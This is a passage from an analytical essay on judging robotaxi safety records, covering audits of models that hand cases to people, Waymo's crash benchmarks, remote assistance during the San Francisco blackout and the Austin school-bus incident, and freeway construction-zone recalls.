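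Human intervention creates a further difficulty in driving. A lender can run a model on old applications to see what it would have recommended. But after a safety driver takes the wheel, the car is no longer where the software would have put it, and other drivers have reacted to where it actually went. The record therefore lacks both what the software would have done next and what would have happened as a result.

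### Recovering the missing answers

In a silent trial, the model receives live inputs and records its answers, but nobody sees or acts on them. *The silent trial* describes a model that looks for blocked kidneys in infants. In development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it had a 90% chance of ranking a random affected patient above a random unaffected one. In its silent trial, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The developers found that the children's ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

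Silent trials work here because doctors find out whether the kidney was blocked regardless of what the model predicted. They also work only if acting on the model's prediction would not have changed the next input, which is a reasonable assumption for a scan but not for a moving car. Even in medicine, silent trials differ widely in terminology and reporting and have no formal guidance, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals monitor AI tools.

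Random audits require less data. In such an audit, the model must answer a small, randomly chosen share of the cases it would normally hand over. Choe and colleagues show that this is enough to estimate how the model would perform "had it not been allowed to abstain", provided that every input has at least some minimum chance of getting an answer. If the model always abstains on certain inputs, this performance cannot be estimated, because the model could be arbitrarily bad on them. The researchers suggest that auditors could write the minimum chance into their agreements with vendors, who would not have to reveal how their models work. In the worked example, an audit of 5% of the handovers would cover 950 cases per million inputs and find about 19 errors by A or 190 by B.

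The model's answer in an audit need not affect anybody. A hospital can log it and let the clinician decide as usual. A self-driving car company can't safely let the car handle even one in a hundred encounters with a fire hose, so its audit has to record what the car planned to do without letting it act. The audited cases must also be new to the model, since it may do well on old ones only because it was trained on them.

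Sometimes the logs contain only the human's answers for the cases a model hands over. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) estimates the human's contribution by comparing cases on either side of the handover threshold. If a model hands over every case below 90% confidence, the cases at 89% and 91% are probably much alike, so a jump in accuracy between them estimates what the human adds at that point. This requires nothing beyond the existing logs, but it covers only borderline cases. An input that leaves the model with 30% confidence, or one that it has never been allowed to receive, may be quite different.

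For driving, the closest substitute is a replay in simulation, which Waymo has published. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven in and around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, plus 65,000 miles with nobody there. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated the next few seconds by feeding the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from before the takeover into the software that had been running at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's actual position, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

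More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact. The rest would have added 29 contacts to the 18 that actually happened, so the operators kept well over half of the total of 47 out of the record. Five of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag would be expected to go off, were also simulated. None of the 47 would be expected to cause a severe injury, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user. This unusually good evidence suggests that the actual record in 2019 understated the contacts the software would have had alone by a factor of about 2.6, which is large but far below the hundredfold gap in the earlier thought experiment.

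The estimate depends on Waymo's own models of human reactions. Each model produces one response, although real drivers would vary, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". They used the 2019 software because Waymo had already used those same takeovers to improve later versions. Most importantly, simulating a few seconds works much better for a safety driver's sudden swerve than for a remote assistant's advice about a blocked street, whose effects may take minutes to appear. No comparable estimate exists for Waymo's current fleet, which has no safety drivers.

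### Waymo's crash record and its benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. It had roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate, and 3 serious ones, compared with about 58. A count as small as 3 could vary considerably by chance, but if we treat the human benchmark as exact, the reduction in serious crashes is still very likely between 85% and 99%.

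These figures depend on what counts as a comparable human driver. Waymo starts with police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is the right one to compare with a single fleet's.

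The next step adjusts for location within a city. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown. The benchmark is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report all of theirs. Without this last correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes, so that comparison may even be slightly biased against Waymo.

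The adjustment for location seems to matter more, at least in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, used 1.27. That figure covers the whole urbanised area around the city, is not weighted towards the streets Waymo uses most, and leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo is probably right that dense streets are the fairer comparison, but the fivefold difference shows how much the result can depend on the choice of benchmark.

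It is therefore reassuring that the IIHS study also found a lower crash rate for the cars. The study used company reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about a fifth of them to the police. Over some 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars drove few miles, their crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers.

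Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern safety features. The gap is therefore not simply a result of comparing new cars with old ones.

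These results are strong evidence that Waymo's whole system, including its maps, weather rules and remote staff, has far fewer injury crashes than ordinary traffic on similar streets. They are also evidence against the claim that the system's safety record comes entirely from avoiding hard cases. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down by 96%, and when somebody runs a red light, a car has about a second to react, which is too little time for a remote assistant to help.

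Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for the hour because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is appropriate if the question is what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Robotaxis also often travel empty, with no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS comparison, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

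Crash counts also leave out incidents that don't end in a collision. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone. Nobody was hurt, so none of those incidents would appear in an injury rate. The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it contributed, for instance by making another car swerve. Most importantly, the published rates count assisted and unassisted miles together. In terms of the worked example, these rates give an excellent estimate of the errors that got through but no information about the 19,000 cases that went to people.

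Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen during turns. This method can include every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for them because it considers its mileage too small. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, contains the standard calculation of how far automated cars would have to drive without a single death to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

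Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the human one, we need n to be so large that cars with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 275 million miles. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer and works for any rare event.

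Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's requirement, but that requirement assumes no deaths. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. The requirement also depends on the benchmark. On the surface streets in the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, twice RAND's national death rate. Against that figure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. For injuries, RAND's requirement is only 3.9 million miles without an injury, so Waymo can make confident claims about injuries but not about deaths.

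All of this treats every mile as a sample from the same distribution. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), noted that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo keeps retraining its system, which breaks that assumption. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) that such changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles.

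The objection to pooling miles from different software versions is sound, but much of the distance is recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the total dates from the first half of 2026. The older miles could make the current software look worse than it is if updates improved it, or better if an update introduced a fault that has not yet shown up. Waymo answers that research on car safety routinely pools different versions of a technology.

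Pooling data from different releases is also less necessary now. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet covers nearly four million miles a week. Dividing three by the human rate of serious-injury crashes, 0.21 per million miles, gives about 14 million miles. If a new release ran on the whole fleet without such a crash, Waymo could therefore show within a month that it was better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries. Driving enough miles without a death to support RAND's claim about deaths would take about sixteen months, by which time the company would have replaced the software several times. Separate rates for each release would resolve much of Reimer's objection as it applies to injuries, but Waymo's published rates combine releases.

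### When drivers choose the easy miles

A driverless Waymo has to deal with whatever it meets on a trip, even if it does so by stopping and asking for help. Tesla's safety reports are a very different kind of record. They compared the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The driver decides when to use Autopilot, and therefore which miles count toward each average.

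People tend to use driving automation on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on city streets, and that automation doesn't change either rate. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on freeways, the overall rate is 0.65 crashes per million miles with automation and 1.55 without it. Automation would appear to prevent 58% of crashes, although it prevents none in this example.

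Critics have therefore tried to make the two sets of crash rates comparable. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines changes that Tesla made to its past figures, and Goodall has separately developed ways to adjust such rates when the data are sparse. The adjustment is difficult because outsiders need to know who drove the miles and where, as well as how many there were. Waymo's benchmark avoids the biggest part of the problem by excluding freeways from both sides of the comparison.

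Drivers also choose when to use the system based on conditions other than road type. Somebody who sees roadworks, heavy rain or a confusing junction ahead may switch it off, and the hard stretch then counts as manual driving. Federal crash-reporting rules cover some of these cases, because companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, but they do not cover a crash where the driver took over a mile earlier. Tesla could allow a much fairer comparison by publishing its automated and manual miles by road type, weather and time of day, but those figures would still not show what drivers had noticed before they took over.

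## How much robotaxis depend on people, and what happens when those people fail

A driver who is worried about the road ahead can switch Autopilot off. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do that, so when its software has low confidence in what to do, the car must carry on, stop, or request help from a person elsewhere. Companies don't publish how often robotaxis request help or how much the answers change what the cars do. Those figures would help us judge whether the model or the people deserve the credit for the safety record. In 2026, though, a senator's questions, a regulator's inquiry into a blackout, and an investigation of a car that passed a school bus revealed details of how remote help works and how it fails.

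### A remote assistance session, step by step

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. The other six companies sent similar letters, and together the replies give a reasonably clear picture of a remote session.

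The car usually initiates the request for human help. According to Waymo's letter, its automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed." The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, and others are about how to get around an obstacle. Tesla's passengers can also call for help.

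The agent then looks at the scene. Waymo's agents have the camera feeds and three-dimensional view described earlier. Zoox's agents also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the car's planned next move. A Motional car sends a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

The agent sends back an answer, an approval or a suggested path, which the software can still reject or delay. In a video that Waymo cites, a car waits before following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make space, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so.

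Waymo says the average exchange between a car and a remote worker takes "a matter of seconds". The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from its American centres and about 250 from the Philippines. A car moving at 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which is a good reason not to have someone that far away steer it around a pedestrian. The delay matters much less when the car has stopped and needs guidance about traffic cones.

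If nobody answers a vehicle's request for help, the result depends on the request. Waymo's software resolves most of its requests before an agent replies, and an Aurora lorry would pull off the freeway. But some requests delay the car until a person deals with them, and these caused most of the problems in San Francisco.

The companies differ most in how much direct control a remote worker has over the car's movement. If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's staff can take over the controls of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort that avoids waiting for someone to collect the car, but it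 meets SAE International's definition of remote driving. Tesla did not say how often it happens.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistance sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them human input changed the car's plan. All seven refused to say how often their staff help, according to his office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

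Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" to how well its software performs, because the car resolves the vast majority of them alone. That is a fair objection to the first figure, but the second figure would have resolved it, and Waymo withheld that too, as a trade secret. May Mobility replied that companies count sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Regulators could solve that problem by writing a common definition of a session.

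Motional came closest to an answer, but it gave only the shares of its remote interactions, not how many there were. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and only about 6% by 2026, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by about 89%. If that number grew, the total may have fallen much less, or even risen.

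Markey's report also found that Waymo is the only one of the companies that employs remote assistants overseas, and that about half its agents hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Average one-way delays across the companies ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo replied that an independent auditor, TÜV SÜD, had visited one of its centres in 2025 and confirmed that its staff give assistance and do not drive, but whether they drive was never the most important question. Markey has since asked federal regulators to investigate and is drafting a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

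### What seventy agents can and cannot prove

Waymo reported that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. A post on Human Progress, a website that collects data on improvements in living standards, took this as hard evidence that the system handles "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". It compared Waymo's ratio of roughly one agent to 43 cars with the one to three that Chinese regulators long required and the one to 20 that the Chinese company Pony.ai reported in 2025.

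The staffing level rules out the suspicion that people are secretly driving these cars remotely. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 12 mph, their four million miles a week take about 333,000 hours, so agents could attend to at most 3.5% of the driving even if they never paused.

We can infer much less from it about how often the cars need help. Seventy agents supply 70 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 705,600 agent-minutes a week, or one agent-minute for every 5.7 miles. If a session lasts s minutes on average and agents spend a share u of their time on sessions, there is one session every 5.7 × s/u miles.

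| Average session | Share of time agents are busy | Sessions a week | Miles per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 75% | 2,117,000 | 1.9 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 706,000 | 5.7 |
| 1 minute | 25% | 176,000 | 23 |
| 2 minutes | 5% | 18,000 | 227 |

The same 70 people could be helping several times per ride or less than once every twenty rides. I would give the last row less weight than the others, but a company might well keep idle staff in reserve for emergencies, and some agents do other work.

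After a Waymo struck a student in California, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

Cruise, Waymo's former rival, is the only large American operator to have disclosed how often its cars requested help, and it did so under pressure. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The company confirmed that its cars requested help every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they spent 2–4% of driving time in remote assistance. At an average of 10 mph, each session would have lasted roughly half a minute to a minute. These figures are three years old and describe different software, so they don't indicate Waymo's current rate. But most of Cruise's 2–4% range falls below Waymo's ceiling of 3.5%,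 so the staffing figures alone can't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially over time, which may well be true.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop. This mostly worked, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some of them, the cars first sent a request for a person to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

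Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections until they received one. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that, under the regulator's definition, lasted at least two minutes and left the car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion and that an agent's help may not always have been necessary.

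The city was more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. One bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo in the way and had to move it before other crews could get in.

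The city warns that its records probably miss many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. The incidents involving the ambulance and the blocked fire crew are specific enough to count as evidence despite these limits, and a crash rate would not include them.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services, the next source of human help, also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the more than two and a half hours of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, five calls to the hotline had produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times during the blackout,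 and first responders moved at least two of the cars.

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, writes that a system arguably belongs in Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Smith has spent four years asking SAE International to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition, because the present definition lets a car stop in its lane.

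Both points seem right. The software recognised that the traffic lights were out and asked for help, as its designers intended. But the designers had also decided that a car should wait at the intersection if it got no answer, and that choice is part of the system however quickly agents reply.

### Why one cause can defeat a fallback built for many

Companies can share a small pool of agents among many cars because few cars need help at the same moment. Suppose N cars each send r requests a minute, and an agent spends s minutes on each request. On average, N × r × s agents are busy. If 800 cars each send one request every 30 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds, the average is 800 × 1/30 × 0.5, or about 13 agents.

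If requests are independent, as when one car meets a mattress in the road and another meets a double-parked van, they tend to be spread out over time. The number of agents needed then varies around 13 with a standard deviation of about √13, or 3.7, and a pool of 25 would be too small only about 0.1% of the time.

In a blackout, cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Suppose that every car now reaches a dark traffic light and asks for confirmation after every three minutes of driving. Keeping up would take 133 agents, but there are only 25, who can answer 50 requests a minute. The queue grows until most of the fleet is waiting. It levels off with about 150 cars driving, 25 getting an answer and 625 standing still, with an average wait of twelve and a half minutes.

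These numbers are invented, and the real queue was evidently shorter for most cars. They show how a fleet can come to a stop even when every request is easy and no agent makes a mistake. Congestion makes this worse because a waiting car blocks the cars behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that Saturday, so the order in which agents answer requests can matter as much as how fast they answer.

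As a company grows, matching its staff closely to normal demand makes it more efficient but also more vulnerable to surges in requests across the whole fleet. With 8,000 cars instead of 800, average demand rises to 133 agents, but random variation rises only to about 12. A pool of 170 agents would therefore give roughly the same protection against ordinary bad luck as 25 did before. The small company has 88% more agents than it needs on average, and the large one has only 28% more. If an event raises requests by half across the whole fleet, the small company can still just about cope, but the large one cannot.

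The same event can also damage the fallback. The outage hit Waymo's depots, which is why the company had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests. In an earthquake, cars might lose traffic lights, maps, network connections and retrieval crews within a few minutes.

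Waymo could keep five times as many agents on standby, but they would have little to do on most days. It chose mainly to reduce the need for them. It now receives an alert when requests for help at dark traffic lights suddenly rise, and it can mark an area as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that cars in a marked area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also apologised, trained more hotline staff and set up a way to rank urgent problems. It would not tell the city how many agents it has per car, how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

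The new rule for dark traffic lights removes a human check, which makes it a useful test for the dispute over track records. If the cars cross dark intersections as safely as before, the human confirmations were mostly unnecessary, and there is some support for the view that the track record reflects robustness. The cars made thousands of these crossings in December, so this seems the likelier result. But a person or an alert still has to identify the outage, and the new rule does little to help in a flood or when the phone network fails. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. That seems better than learning how to handle each kind of disaster only after it happens.

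### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco the people were too slow. Three weeks later in Austin, a person answered promptly enough and got it wrong.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Texas after a remote agent wrongly answered its question. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, on a clear, dry day, the bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo, coming the other way, stopped at first, but three human drivers went past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms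 still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software had done the hard part by detecting that the car might have to stop and that its assessment was uncertain. The car was right to wait, and would presumably have waited a little longer if the agent's answer had not led it to move when it shouldn't have.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, and Markey's report treats Austin as a reason to doubt them. The doubt is justified, but only for some kinds of advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. But the car in Austin asked about the bus because its own reading was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. Suppose the software estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time.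 After a "No", the probability of active signals drops to about 8%, and following the agent's answer looks sensible. If agents are right only 80% of the time on the confusing scenes that cars send them, the probability is still 50%, and the car should stay put.

A company could require a second opinion before accepting the more dangerous answer, because a mistaken "No" could kill a child, while an unnecessary wait behind a school bus delays the ride by a minute.

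The report also raises the questions of whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had sent outdated pictures. The agent was in Michigan, so the overseas staff were not to blame. A delay also seems unlikely to be the cause, since the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

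Waymo replied to the wider criticism in Carrier Management (2026), saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that it is confident of doing better than human drivers. The comparison with human drivers is somewhat plausible, because five of them broke the same law within moments at the scene in Austin. Still, Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators are now asking whether the repair worked.

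Austin also shows that the earlier worked example was too simple, because it counted every case the model handed to a person as safe. In that example, people received 19,000 cases per million, on which model A would have made 380 errors and model B 3,800. If people get 1% of these cases wrong, they make 190 errors, about 95% fewer than B would have made and 50% fewer than A. If they get 3% wrong, they make 570, and A would do better without them. A human check that was clearly worth having when the model was poor can therefore add errors as the model improves, and a company will notice only if it checks its agents' answers against what was really there.

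### Safety drivers and the limits of attention

A safety driver avoids some of these problems because they are already in the car, have seen the last few minutes of road, and can intervene without a request from the car. But they have to keep watching the car even though they rarely need to intervene.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why relying on people to back up automation gets harder as the automation improves. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. They also leave that person the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than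 about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over only in a crisis may be less skilled just when the task is harder than usual.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

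Uber had relied on the safety driver to cover such gaps. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control, and added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom reviewed footage from the driver-facing camera.

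Research suggests that attention is a problem for people who supervise automation in general, not just for Vasquez. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review, found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, then put an object in its path that the car would not avoid. Reminders kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still hit the object, many apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have caught Vasquez but not these participants, because they were watching the road.

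Waymo's simulations of its 2019 takeovers in Phoenix, by contrast, suggest that careful selection and supervision can keep safety drivers useful. They estimate that Waymo's trained operators prevented more contacts than actually happened. Those operators were professionals on a job, though, and their success does not mean that ordinary owners would do as well. Waymo learned this early. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that employees who tested a system in 2013 that handed control back to the driver had napped, put on make-up and played with their phones, and that the company then gave up on the system.

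Remote assistance partly addresses the vigilance problem, since agents respond to questions rather than watching for hours. Waymo retests its agents every six months, and May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's agents work twelve-hour shifts, which sounds long for a job that depends on judgment. Waymo assesses its agents on accuracy and handling time, but measuring handling time could discourage them from taking a longer look at a bus.

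Under this arrangement, nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake with high confidence, as with the fire hose in the earlier example. When an agent is called in, they haven't been following the scene and have only seconds to understand it. If the software keeps improving, requests for help should become rarer and more unusual, so each agent will have less experience of the cases that matter most. Waymo trains its agents partly on replays of real events, which prepares them well for the kinds of problems its cars have already had, but probably less well for new ones.

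## What happens when a driverless service widens its domain

A fleet is most likely to meet new kinds of problems when its owner lets it drive somewhere new. Waymo has done this repeatedly since late 2025 by taking passengers onto freeways and opening in many more cities. Each expansion exposed the model to inputs that earlier limits had kept out, so each is a rough natural experiment on its robustness.

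In the worked example, the handover hid most of the difference between models A and B. Removing such a limit lets an observer notice from far fewer cases that one model is worse.

If the avoidance reading is right, errors should rise sharply when the domain widens, and fixing one fault should do little to prevent the next. If the robustness reading is right, errors should rise only slightly, and fixes should also help with later faults. Engineers who judge the whole system would not predict how errors will change, but they would count a prompt withdrawal as a safeguard working as intended.

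Real widenings are less clear-cut than the example because companies prepare for them. Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it took the public there, so freeways were not new to the model. The main change was that many more cars were now exposed to rare freeway events. Permits are also a poor guide to when a widening starts. A company must name its ODD when it applies to California's DMV for a deployment permit, according to CPUC (2026), the state commission that also oversees robotaxi services. But the permitted area can be larger than the area in use. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo had no timetable for serving the new parts when the DMV enlarged its area.

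### A year on the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A year later it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeways have few pedestrians and no cross traffic, but traffic is fast and some lanes close overnight for roadworks.

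Roadworks twice led Waymo to restrict freeway driving. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, describes these events.

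Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had new software by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more for cars that had entered one. The remedy combined a better model, a somewhat narrower domain and more human help, so nobody could have told from a good record afterwards which of them was responsible.

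Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove without passengers.

The improvement did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

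The sources disagree about that last date, and the date affects how we judge the update. Sataua reports that three Waymos entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which would be a day before the update. This is probably the event that the recall papers date to 9 November, three days after the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the Burlingame entry in the previous week, which fits the later date and would mean that the update failed within days.

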